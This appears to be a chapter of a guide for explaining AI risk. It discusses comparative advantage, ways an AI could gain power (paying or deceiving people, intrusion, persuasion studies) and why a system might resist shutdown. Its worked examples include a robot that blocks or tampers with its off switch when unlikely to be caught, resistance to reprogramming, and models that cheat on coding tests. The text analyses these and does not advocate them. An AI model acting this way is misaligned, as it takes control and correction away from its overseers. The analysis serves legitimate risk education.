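Economists have a reply to the worry that AI will do everything better. Two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. This is the principle of *comparative advantage*, which David Ricardo illustrated with England and Portugal trading cloth and wine. Here it is with invented figures for AI:

| | One AI-hour | One human-hour |
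|---|---|---|
| Food it can make | 100 | 1 |
| Or hardware it can make | 100 | 0.5 |
| Hardware given up for each unit of food | 1 | 0.5 |

The AI system is 100 times better than a person at making food and 200 times better at making hardware. But it gives up one unit of hardware for each unit of food it makes, while a person gives up only half a unit.

Suppose that they agree to swap 1 unit of food for 0.75 units of hardware. A person who wants hardware could make 0.5 units in an hour. If they spend the hour on food and swap it, they get 0.75. The AI system gets a unit of food for 0.75 units of hardware, and making the food itself would have cost it a whole unit. Both are better off. (An AI system doesn't eat, of course. "Food" stands for anything people can make that the system has a use for, and if there is no such thing, there is no trade.)

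The AI system gains 0.25 units of hardware for every unit of food traded. Since it makes 100 units of hardware an hour, that saves it nine seconds. If it needs ten seconds to arrange the swap and check the food, it is better off not trading. One reader of *why comparative advantage does not help horses*, an online essay, compares this to a toddler's offer to make dinner from $77 worth of ingredients, which might not be worth accepting at any price.

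The principle can still be good news for workers. In *Plentiful, High Paying Jobs in the Age of AI* (2024), the economist Noah Smith accepts that AI may become better than people at every conceivable task, but he still thinks it possible, perhaps likely, that the vast majority of people will have well-paid jobs. Whether he is right depends largely on how scarce AI time is. In the example, an hour of human food production replaces 36 seconds of AI time, so nobody who can hire either will pay a person more for that hour than those 36 seconds cost. They could be expensive if there is far more valuable work than the available AI systems can do, but they will cost almost nothing if anyone can cheaply run another copy.

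### Why trade doesn't guarantee a living

Suppose that a person needs 3 units of food a day and works for eight hours. At 1 unit an hour, they make 8 units, which is enough to eat and leaves some to trade. Now suppose that AI companies buy up the good farmland, and that on the remaining land a person can make only 0.25 units of food or 0.125 units of hardware an hour. The person still gives up half a unit of hardware to make a unit of food, so people and AI systems still both gain by trading a unit of food for 0.75 units of hardware. But the person can now make at most 2 units of food a day, so they starve.

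Comparative advantage depends only on the ratio between the things each side can make, so it doesn't show whether either side makes enough to live on. *On Comparative Advantage & AGI*, by charlesd353, explains that the principle determines who should do which job to maximise output, but not what anyone gets paid. Comparative advantage already applies to the around a billion people in Africa who can't afford a healthy diet today. Séb Krier of Google DeepMind, who built a tool to demonstrate the principle for people and AI, acknowledges that comparative advantage isn't enough to ensure that people flourish.

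Horses are the usual example of how badly this can go. When engines took over their work, there may still have been useful jobs for horses, but too few that covered the cost of their oats. According to charlesd353, a reader of *why comparative advantage does not help horses*, the number of horses has fallen by about 40 per cent worldwide since 1890 and by 90 per cent in Europe. Another reader says the number in the United States fell from around 20 million in 1912 to 4.5 million in 1959, then recovered to about 6.65 million. That reader thinks people now keep horses because they enjoy riding them, which would put horses in much the same position as gorillas.

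Unlike horses, people start out owning the land and the AI companies, and they could vote to tax the machines that replaced them. Their governments already pay pensions and disability benefits to people who can't earn enough. charlesd353 therefore looks beyond wages to a basic income or a share in the ownership of AI profits, which could let people live very well even if nobody needed their labour. The horse example shows that comparative advantage wouldn't be enough to protect people, but it doesn't rule out other protections.

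### Why trade doesn't prevent seizure

Pensions and shares are worth something only while someone enforces them. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* makes the related point that each country in Ricardo's model can refuse to trade and look after itself, so neither will accept a deal that leaves it worse off than it would be alone. Horses had no such choice, because their owners decided what work they did and whether to feed them afterwards.

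Suppose that a farmer sells an AI system 4 units of food a day, and that the system gains 0.25 units of hardware from each, or 1 unit of hardware a day. The farmer won't sell the field, but covering it with solar panels would be worth 5 units of hardware a day to the system, 4 more than trading. If seizing the field takes 100 units, the system makes up for them in 25 days. If police, courts and other AI systems raise that to 100,000 units, it takes 25,000 days, or about 68 years, and only a very patient system would find that attractive.

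The trade is equally good for both sides in each case. The cases differ in how hard it is to take the field by force, which Ricardo's model leaves out. European settlers in North America traded with Native Americans for furs, and both sides profited, but the settlers also took much of the Native Americans' land. Yudkowsky uses the same history to argue that trade won't protect people from a superintelligence.

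So anyone who says that AI systems will trade with people instead of robbing them is assuming that robbery would be difficult or that the systems wouldn't want to commit it. Either may be true, but the first assumption contradicts the premise about power and the second contradicts the premise about mismatch, so the economics of trade can't establish either one.

### Using the comparison fairly

The gorilla comparison supports the premise about power, but it needs to come with the main difference between the two cases. A few sentences can cover both: "Gorillas are stronger than we are, but their survival depends on us, even when we're fond of them. Some people worry that AI could put us in the gorillas' position. The big difference is that gorillas had no say in what humans would be like, while we're building these systems ourselves, so a lot depends on whether we can get their goals right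 before that happens."

Comparisons with animals can also give listeners a false picture of AI. Carlsmith describes Timothy Treadwell, an activist who spent thirteen summers among grizzly bears in Alaska, petting them and talking to them, until one killed him and his girlfriend in 2003. A man who helped to clean up the site thought Treadwell had treated the bears like people in bear costumes. Carlsmith expects the opposite confusion with AI systems, which will be "wearing human costumes". Developers train them to seem human, and the systems may have reasons to seem more human than they are. Listeners who imagine a new species as something wild and silent may not connect the warning with a polite assistant.

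## Explaining how intelligence could become power in the world

People took over the gorillas' forests with axes, roads and rifles, which take hands to make and use. A program has no hands, so some listeners think it could outwit everyone on Earth and still be unable to move physical objects.

An AI system would not need a robot body to do harm. Much of the power in a modern society is exercised through messages that people and machines act on, and a program can send messages. A chief executive, for example, can close a factory without touching a machine, by emailing the staff to switch everything off.

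When a boss emails the staff of a factory to close it, they obey because they recognise the sender as their boss. They would ignore a program that wrote to them in its own name, so the example doesn't show that a program could close the factory. A program needs some way of getting people or machines to comply.

### What a program could do without hands

One way an AI could gain power in the world is to pay people to act for it. Software can earn money by selling work that exists only on a computer, such as translations or code, and people who take small jobs online often never meet the client. Someone who accepts £40 to collect a parcel and plug in what's inside needn't know that an AI is paying. An AI can also persuade people to help, or deceive them, which takes fewer resources than payment or persuasion. But banks ask their customers for identification, and people who receive odd requests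 sometimes call the police.

An AI system that broke into computers could control machines without going through a human. Pumps, warehouses and power stations run on software that accepts commands from anyone with the right password. Their owners can change the passwords, disconnect the network or send someone to turn a valve by hand if they notice in time.

Copying and speed make everything else more effective. Ten thousand copies of a program, working round the clock at human speed, do 240,000 hours of work a day. One person working eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would need 120 years to do the same. This assumes that the work divides neatly into 10,000 parts, which it often doesn't. It also assumes that the system has enough chips and electricity to run every copy, and somebody owns and pays for those.

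People may also give a system authority, so it might not need money, trickery or theft to gain power. A reader's comment on *Ten counter-arguments that AI is (not) an existential risk (for now)*, an essay by an AI researcher, describes how this could happen in a company. The board insists that the chief executive consult an AI system. When she overrules it and turns out to be wrong, the shareholders trust the system a little more. Rival companies also consult AI systems, so the board can't easily stop. After this has happened enough times, she could lose her job for overruling the system, which leaves her in charge in name only.

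AI Impacts objects that people don't generally lose power by owning software that is far better than they are, even when it makes many "decisions" while carrying out their wishes. A driver who lets a satnav choose every turn still decides where to go. But this is reassuring only if the driver would notice the car heading somewhere else. If software wrote a company's ten-year investment plan, it would be much harder to tell whether the plan served the company's goals.

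The essay agrees that developers will build agents and favour competent ones, but calls it "a huge leap" from there to a future that AI controls. All the methods above have obstacles, and listing the methods doesn't show that a system could combine them while people were trying to stop it. People explaining AI risk often use chess to argue that it could.

### Predicting the winner without the moves

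An amateur playing the best chess program can be very confident that he will lose, even though he can't say which moves will beat him. If he could, he would be as good as the program.

Chess players measure this confidence with Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. If two players' ratings differ by *D* points, the weaker player's expected score per game is

1/(1 + 10^(*D*/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as half. For a gap of 400 points, 10^(400/400) is 10, so the weaker player can expect 1/11, or about 0.09. A gap of 800 points gives 1/101, or about 0.01, and one of 1,200 gives 1/1,001, or about 0.001. (An expected score of 0.01 could mean one win in 100 games or two draws.)

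The formula uses only the players' ratings, which come from past results, so it can predict the winner without predicting any moves. Similarly, an explainer may be unable to describe exactly how a superintelligence would win, but that doesn't refute the claim that it would, because anyone who could work out its best plan would have to plan as well as it does.

A chess rating summarizes many games against opponents of known strength, but nobody has a record of contests between superintelligent systems and governments, so there is no *D* to put into the formula. Chess illustrates what a large gap in skill would mean if the world worked like chess. Explainers can also use the analogy to avoid ever describing a plan, which makes their claim hard to test. They do better to describe a few ordinary routes, like those above, and admit that the real one might be different.

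### When the weaker player starts with more

Chess players begin with equal armies. When they don't, skill counts for less.

In 2016 the chess program Komodo played four games against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, and gave him an advantage in each. Komodo started two games a pawn down and one with a lesser piece in place of a rook, and in the last it let him make several moves before it began. They drew three games and Komodo won the fourth, so Nakamura averaged 0.375 points a game. Under the Elo formula, a player would expect that score against an opponent only about 90 rating points stronger. Programs and people have separate rating lists, so the true gap between the two is a guess, but if it was 500 rating points, Nakamura could have expected about 0.05 points a game from an equal start. In 2008 the grandmaster Vadim Milov beat Rybka, then the leading program, by 4½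 to 3½ in a match where Rybka began most of the games with less material.

These are short matches, and the handicaps were small. A grandmaster who starts a slow game with an extra queen should beat any program.

People would start a contest with AI systems with far more resources, since they own the land, the power stations, the armies and the computers that the systems run on. Someone who expects people to stay in charge can argue that this is like starting a chess game several queens ahead.

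The usual reply is that people's advantage over AI systems might not last. A company that lets an AI system run its warehouses is giving it control over resources, and may do so gladly. The advantage is also useful only if people know they are in a contest. If a system behaved well until it controlled a great deal, people might not use their advantage while they still had it. Whether they would notice in time is discussed under the fifth premise.

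Luck also plays a larger part in the world than it does in chess. If a coin toss settled half of all contests and skill settled the rest, the weaker side would win about a quarter of the time, even with a gap of 1,200 rating points. Over 25 such contests, though, its chance of winning a majority would be only about 0.3 per cent, because luck tends to even out over a long series. Casinos make money from roulette for the same reason.

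### AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes the fullest case against inferring power from capability. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to change a great deal.

Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to modify one's environment. Like critics who attribute humans' power over gorillas to culture, they think people owe this ability to their tools and knowledge. They see AI as another tool, so they think AI systems should be compared with people who use AI. In chess, the program's speed matters so much that a human partner can hardly do better than defer to it, but they think few real tasks are like that.

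Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing. In their view, people who fear superintelligence assume that a very capable system can't be kept from gaining power, and therefore concentrate on giving it the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep it from gaining power. They suggest methods that engineers already use, such as giving each program access only to what its task requires, stopping operations automatically when they exceed a safety limit, and making actions reversible.

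Their other main argument is that organisations adopt new technology slowly. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, factories gained little from electricity, because their owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around it. Hospitals have reason to be even slower. A tool for predicting sepsis seemed accurate when Epic, the company that made it, tested it, but it missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. On this view, a system will have to work well in minor jobs before anyone trusts it with important ones, so a system that takes orders absurdly literally will fail early.

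This is a good answer to the worry that people will soon hand over every important decision, but a weaker one to computer intrusion, since an AI system could break into a hospital's network even if the hospital had never adopted it. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on better computer security to deal with intrusion. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, because it involves secret capabilities and needs separate study. That is reasonable in an essay about the economy, but the military is where an AI system's decisions could lead most directly to the use of force.

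The essay itself describes the pressure to loosen control. Narayanan and Kapoor write that if a person has to approve everything an AI system does, either the person starts approving things without checking them or a less safe competitor wins. They favour monitoring and audits instead, and expect the market to help because badly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes. Their best example is self-driving cars, where Waymo has a reputation for caution and leads the industry, while its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence. Their counterexample is social media, where it is hard to prove which product caused which harm, so neither the market nor regulators did much. An explainer might ask the listener whether an AI system that advises thousands of companies would be more like self-driving cars or social media.

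*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. Electricity also spread slowly, but it ended up in nearly every building. A slow spread gives people valuable extra time to respond, but it doesn't determine who will be in control at the end.

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects AI systems to begin improving AI within two to ten years. Each generation would help build a better one, until the systems are good enough to make today's estimates of what AI can't do irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, answer that many of the limits lie outside the systems. A better design doesn't change the law on medical devices or give a program permission to use a company's bank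 account. They add in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if such self-improvement happens.

### Limits that thinking can't remove

Some of those outside limits are physical. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, passed the best human players within hours because it could play millions of games inside a computer. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that self-driving cars, which learned through a similar cycle of practice, took over two decades because they had to practise on roads with people on them. They expect similarly slow progress in drug testing and economic policy, where learning means experimenting on people and societies won't allow unlimited experiments.

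Suppose that developing a drug takes ten years, two of them spent thinking and eight on four rounds of two-year trials. A system that does all the thinking instantly would save only two years, because the trials would still take eight. A superintelligence therefore couldn't invent everything over a weekend, since some inventions need trials like these.

But a better thinker might need fewer rounds. If it picks the right molecule first time, one round is enough, and the ten years shrink to two. It could also test several molecules at once if it had enough laboratories. How much time better thinking saves depends on how much anyone can work out from existing data, which surely varies from subject to subject. Predicting the weather a month ahead, for example, may be impossible however intelligent the forecaster is.

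The delays also slow some routes to power more than others. Testing a drug takes years, but a program can try a password or a sales pitch and get a result within seconds or minutes. Slow experiments therefore limit what an AI system could invent more than what it could do with existing computers and people.

### Companies

The argument that competent agents with the wrong goals pose an existential risk seems to apply to corporations too, as AI Impacts notes. An aircraft manufacturer, for example, can do things that no individual could, and it pursues profit more steadily than most people pursue any goal, yet few people expect it to take over the world. Anyone who makes the argument therefore has to explain why corporations aren't an existential risk.

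Companies are kept in check partly because they consist of people, who can refuse an order, resign or talk to a journalist. They also make decisions only as fast as people can discuss them, and regulators employ people of similar ability, some of whom may have worked for the companies they regulate. These restraints might not apply to an AI system with thousands of copies. The copies might all go along with the same plan, and a regulator without AI of its own couldn't keep up with them.

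Companies haven't always stayed under control, either. The East India Company had its own army and ruled much of India for about a century before the British government took over in 1858. Narayanan and Kapoor list industries, including mining, meatpacking and steamboats, in which companies competed by neglecting safety until regulation made that expensive. A sceptic can fairly cite these cases as evidence that societies eventually control powerful organisations, although they did so after many deaths and were able to try again when they failed.

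### AI systems that check one another

If one AI system tried to seize power, others might stop it. *Ten counter-arguments* compares this with nuclear weapons, arguing that the world would probably be worse if only one country had them. For that reason, it tends to favour making AI models openly available, at least at 2024 levels of capability. Narayanan and Kapoor add that defenders can use AI to find security flaws in their own software before attackers do, and can inspect their systems from the inside, which an intruder can't.

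This is one of the better reasons for hope, and much of it is already normal practice in computer security. Its strength depends on how different the systems are. Suppose ten AI systems each review a transaction, and each has an even chance of spotting a fraud. If their mistakes are independent, a fraud gets past all ten about once in a thousand times. If they all learned from similar data and miss the same frauds, it gets past them half the time, just as it would with a single reviewer.

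The systems also need a reason to protect people. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union restrained each other for four decades, but much of the fighting took place in other countries. Two AI systems with the wrong goals might likewise restrain each other without protecting people. So this objection to the premise about power works only if at least some powerful systems reliably protect people, which is a claim about the third premise.

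Competition also increases the pressure on companies to hand decisions over to AI. Having a variety of AI systems prevents any one of them from dominating, but the competition between them could speed up the handover to AI systems as a whole.

### Persuasion against experts

Persuasion is one proposed route from intelligence to power, and researchers have now tested AI against expert human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 typed conversations. Most of the team work at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models.

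In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then chatted with a person or an AI system that argued for it, without being told which, and rated the proposal again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI system about something non-political. The figures below show how much more each group of persuaders moved opinion than that chat did.

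| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them spent eight hours with the AI system that had beaten them and could see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. They improved by about one point, which could be due to chance.

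The AI normally wrote 294 words in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held it to the debaters' pace and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted the shift in opinion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were hardly any more likely to suspect a persuader of lying when more of the persuader's claims were false.

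So the AI systems seem to have won by writing more, with no sign of the uncanny skill at manipulation that people imagine in a superintelligence. That makes the result less eerie, but not entirely comforting, because people can't train themselves to match a system that writes 300 words a second.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI system or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

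These results bear on Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act *against their own interests*. They had dismissed an earlier test in which participants gave up a £20 bonus, because people often give to charity willingly. By that standard, a £1 donation doesn't refute their prediction. But they also thought skilled people were already close to the limit of persuasion, which evidently wasn't true in typed conversations about policy.

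The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

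The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers by text. A friend, or a salesperson across a table, might do better than the debaters, and most people wouldn't spend a quarter of an hour reading a stranger's case for a policy. Moving someone 13 points on housing or tax is also very different from persuading a bank employee to make an illegal transfer, which would end the employee's career. Hackenburg and colleagues do mention a use closer to the premise about power, in which a misaligned system persuades its auditors. Their experiments didn't test this, and an auditor would presumably be more suspicious than a volunteer.

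Tests of computer intrusion on simulated networks have similar limits. A model that gets from the first computer to the last has shown that it can find weaknesses and link many steps without help. But a real company may have staff who watch for intruders and cut off their connection, and a simulation without such staff can't show whether the model would get past them. The simulated network may also be easier or harder to break into than the networks that matter. And if the testers told the model to attack, its success doesn't show whether it would attack without being told.

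## Explaining why a system might resist being switched off

Most listeners eventually ask why people wouldn't just switch off a dangerous system. Alan Turing raised the same idea in a 1951 radio talk, saying that people might keep machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". More than a third of the experts in Field's survey think people can always do this.

Russell's answer, quoted in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), is that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A system with a job to do has a reason to keep running until the job is done, even if staying on is not itself one of its goals. This is an argument for the fifth premise, that people won't correct the problem in time. It doesn't explain why anyone would need to switch the system off, so a listener who hasn't yet heard why a system's goals might be wrong will find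 it irrelevant.

### The robot and the coffee

Suppose a robot scores 1 if it brings its owner a coffee and 0 if it doesn't, and there is a 10 per cent chance that the owner will switch it off on the way. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 0.9. If it could block the switch without anyone noticing, its expected score would be 1. A robot that always picks the plan with the highest expected score would therefore block the switch, even if it had no fear of death.

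Now suppose that the robot is clumsy, so that the owner catches it tampering 30 per cent of the time and unplugs it at once. Tampering then gives it an expected score of only 0.7, and it leaves the switch alone. A more skilful robot that gets caught 2 per cent of the time expects 0.98, so it tampers. The two robots have exactly the same goal. Good behaviour from a weak system is therefore poor evidence about how a stronger one would behave. (It is also hard to test a claim about systems that don't exist yet, as sceptics will point out.)

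Russell's line leaves out some of the conditions under which a robot would resist being switched off. The robot has to choose plans by their results, and its job has to be unfinished, because once it has delivered the coffee, it has no further reason to stay on. Its score also must not depend on whether it obeyed its owner.

Many listeners will suggest changing that last condition, and they are right to focus on it. If the robot loses a point for blocking the switch, it does better by leaving the switch alone. But it could still lock the kitchen door or talk the owner out of pressing the switch, and the developers would have to think of those too. Another idea is to give the robot a full point for being switched off, so that it has nothing to lose. The robot could then earn the point by switching itself off instead of fetching the coffee. Soares and others tried a more careful version in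 2015. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best result was a robot that was indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

### Instrumental convergence

The same argument applies to almost any task besides getting coffee. A robot can't prove a theorem or water the garden while it is off. In 2008 the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued that self-preservation would be a subgoal of most objectives. Bostrom generalised the idea into the thesis of *instrumental convergence*, that some intermediate goals would help to achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. The usual list includes staying in operation, gaining resources, becoming more capable and keeping one's present goals.

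Money is an everyday example of something that helps with many different goals. A woman who wants to open a bakery and a man who wants to rescue donkeys would both like £100,000.

People might try to repair a faulty system by changing its goals instead of switching it off, and the system might resist that too. If the owner reprograms the coffee robot to make tea, it will stop fetching coffee, so it seems to have the same reason to resist reprogramming as to resist being switched off. Philosophers disagree about this step. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward and Jen Semler, argues that being rational about means doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

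### A theorem about keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, formalized part of the thesis. A small example shows the idea behind their result about shutdown. Suppose a system has to settle permanently into one of four states, one of which is being off, and its goal gives the states scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1. There are 24 ways to assign those scores. The off state gets the 4 in six of them, so in the other 18, or three-quarters, the system does better by staying on.

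Turner and colleagues proved that, in many environments, at least half of the reshuffled versions of any goal favour avoiding shutdown. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, raised the figure to at least three-quarters for an example much like the one above, and it rises further when there are more places to end up. They suggest that perhaps only one in a million ways of scoring the video game Pac-Man would make it best to die immediately.

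The theorem also gives "power" an exact meaning, which is roughly how well a system could do, on average, across many possible goals. If each state's score is a random number between 0 and 1, a system stuck in one state can expect 1/2. A system that can choose between two states can expect 2/3, because it takes the better one. The full definition for a state *s* is

power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of [V(*s*) − R(*s*)],

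where R(*s*) is the score for being in *s*, V(*s*) is the best total score the system can get starting from *s*, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, is how much weight it gives to later scores. The average is over the possible goals. Subtracting R(*s*) leaves out the score for where the system already is, since power concerns the future.

An explainer who says mathematicians have proved that AI will seek power is greatly overstating the result. The proof covers systems that always choose perfectly, in a fully observable world with a finite number of states. The result about shutdown also assumes that the system's only goal is to maximize its average score over an endless future, whereas the coffee robot has a ten-minute errand. Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to hold more widely, but they haven't proved it. They only conjecture that far-sighted systems would gather resources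 at others' expense.

The word "most" needs even more care, because the theorem counts every reshuffled goal equally, as if developers chose goals at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good goal. The theorem shows that a goal chosen at random would probably favour staying on. How far training improves on a random choice is a question about the third premise.

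### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues looked for a system that would have an incentive to leave its off switch alone. In their model, the robot's only aim is to do what is best for a person, but it isn't sure what that is.

For example, suppose a household robot is about to throw out some boxes from the garage. It estimates a 70 per cent chance that they contain rubbish, in which case throwing them out is worth 10 to the owner, and a 30 per cent chance that they contain family photographs, in which case throwing them out is worth −20. The owner knows what is in them. The robot can go ahead without asking, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let the owner stop it.

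| | Rubbish (70%) | Photographs (30%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead without asking | 10 | −20 | 1 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Announce the plan and wait | 10 | 0 | 7 |

The robot does much better by waiting. If the owner reaches for the switch, the robot learns that the boxes contain photographs, and being stopped leaves it better off by its own standard. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot of this kind never has a reason to disable its switch as long as the person always decides correctly.

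People do make mistakes, though. If the owner makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whatever is in the boxes, then waiting is worth

0.7 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.3 × 20 × *e* = 7 − 13*e*.

Waiting is better than going ahead, which is worth 1, as long as *e* is below 6/13, or about 46 per cent. So the robot should defer even to a rather confused owner, but not to one who decides by tossing a coin, because waiting would then be worth only 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

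The more confident the robot is, the less it expects to gain from waiting. If it is 99 per cent sure that the boxes contain rubbish, going ahead is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1*e*, so it defers only if the owner errs less than about 2 per cent of the time. If it is completely certain, rightly or wrongly, it expects to gain nothing by waiting, and to lose something if the owner might err.

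Later papers have extended the model. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) worked out what the robot will do for any set of beliefs and any pattern of human error. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) again found that when the person is imperfect, a robot leaves its switch alone only if it is uncertain.

The game is useful for showing non-specialists that resistance isn't inevitable, but it isn't a solution. It assumes that the robot already aims at what the person wants, and according to the third premise, that is most of what developers don't know how to guarantee. A robot that aimed only to empty the garage could throw out the photographs however unsure it was about the owner's feelings. A robot that learns about its owner for years will also presumably become more confident, and then defer less.

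Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention further limits of their model, in which the robot can learn what the person wants only from the switch. If it could learn this in another way, such as by reading the owner's diary, it might disable the switch, read the diary and then decide for itself what to do. Too much uncertainty is also a problem, since a robot that asks about every box is of little use, and they found that this problem grows with the number of options the robot has.

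### Whether only evolved creatures want to dominate

In a passage that Torres quotes, Pinker says that stories of AI takeover "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He finds it telling that people who predict takeovers seldom imagine an AI that solves problems without wanting to dominate anyone. LeCun has made much the same argument. People compete for status because they evolved in groups where status was an advantage, and nobody will develop a chatbot through that kind of evolution.

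Pinker and LeCun are right that intelligence doesn't bring a desire for power with it, and an explainer should say so immediately. The coffee robot has no such desire, and the argument doesn't require one. The robot blocks its off switch for the same reason that it walks around a chair, because being switched off, like bumping into the chair, would keep it from fetching the coffee.

The objection still has some force. The coffee robot needs only ten undisturbed minutes, unlike a creature that enjoys dominating others and never has enough of it. To go from blocking one switch to permanently disempowering humanity, a system would need a goal it could never finish, or one so ambitious that people would always threaten it. Instrumental convergence doesn't imply that a system would have such a goal.

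Evolution might also influence AI systems indirectly, through human writing. Language models learn from text that includes many characters who don't want to die. A model might pick up something that looks like a survival instinct from them, without having evolved one or worked out that it needs to stay on.

### Wanting power and wanting enough of it

Some philosophers accept that power is useful for most goals but deny that this makes catastrophe likely. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates three claims that people often treat as one. The first is that things such as power would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals. The second is that intelligent agents will probably pursue those things. The third, which the argument for existential risk depends on, is that agents will pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

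Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Almost nobody wants to rule the world, and not only because they expect to fail. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make the same point about countries, which seek power without destroying all their competitors, perhaps because they care at least a little about the people in rival countries.

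In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what a system would tend to do if its desires were picked at random. He finds that it would be biased toward choices that leave less to chance, toward keeping its present desires, and toward choices that leave it more options later. He finds no bias toward anything else on Bostrom's list, such as gaining resources or self-improvement, and concludes that these results support Bostrom's fears weakly at best. Thorstad reports that Gallow also argues that disempowering people might reduce a system's options by leaving it fewer agents to interact with.

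One of Gallow's assumptions looks doubtful. He supposes that we can infer nothing about how much a system likes one possible world from how much it likes another. But a system that likes worlds with coffee on a rainy day probably likes worlds with coffee on a sunny day too. If so, anything that helps to make coffee in general becomes useful to it, and a bias toward resources could reappear.

Thorstad criticises the theorem by imagining that the single off state is replaced with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that a system can enter but never leave. If the small example above had 97 Dreamland states and three others, assigning scores at random would give a Dreamland state the highest score 97 per cent of the time. So either developers can make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland, or a sensible system would see that counting one sheep is much like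 counting another and the number of states doesn't matter. Thorstad sympathises with the second answer, but it also undermines the counting argument that made shutdown look unattractive.

He adds that someone could rob, blackmail or murder an old lady crossing the road, but there is only one way to help her across. The number of bad options doesn't make him more likely to choose one, because his upbringing didn't pick his values at random.

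This seems right about the theorem, but it is reassuring about AI only if training does for a system what an upbringing did for Thorstad. He thinks a superintelligence would need far less than perfect moral learning to see that switching itself off is better than disempowering humanity. As evidence about present systems, he asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer faster, and it refused and gave good reasons. But a model's answer to an ethical question is weak evidence of what it would do, since some models know what users want and still cheat on coding tests. However, none of those cheats came near the degree of misalignment the argument needs, and Thorstad says the same of the examples he discusses.

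An explainer can accept Thorstad's main point without giving up much by saying that a system *might* resist being switched off, and that how far it would go depends on its other goals. The claim that "any intelligent system will want to take over" goes far beyond what anyone has shown.

### Checkpoints

Many people expect humanity to stop a dangerous system long before there is any struggle over switching it off. Pinker's advice about an all-powerful doomsday computer is "don't build one". In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then the chairman of Google's parent company, asked whether humans wouldn't notice what was happening and turn the computers off. Blake Richards and his co-authors, in the Noema essay mentioned in the section on gorillas, argue that an AI would need people to supply its electricity and chips, much as people need plants to produce oxygen, and would therefore want to keep people alive.

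Swoboda and colleagues combine these remarks into the argument that a superintelligence could threaten humanity only after passing several checkpoints, and that people could intervene at each.

| Checkpoint | Why people might stop it there | Why they might not |
|---|---|---|
| Building it | Developers can decide not to | They may not recognise the danger in advance, and their rivals may carry on |
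| Supplying its resources | It depends on people for power and chips | It might earn money and buy them, or persuade people to help |
| Automating the whole economy | This is a long way off and would take many decisions | Each decision could look sensible by itself |
| Giving it access to weapons | Governments can refuse | It might break into military networks |
| Switching it off | People would notice the threat | It might have copies elsewhere, or control services that people can't do without |

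Swoboda and colleagues think that checkpoints after a superintelligence exists are unpromising, because a system that far exceeds people in planning and persuasion would have prepared for them. That follows if you accept the fourth premise, that greater capability brings the power to prevail. But the reply gives no new reason to accept that premise, and a listener who doubts it may reasonably complain that the reply simply assumes the system is as clever as the argument requires. People could also learn a great deal from switching off the many systems that would come before the first superintelligence.

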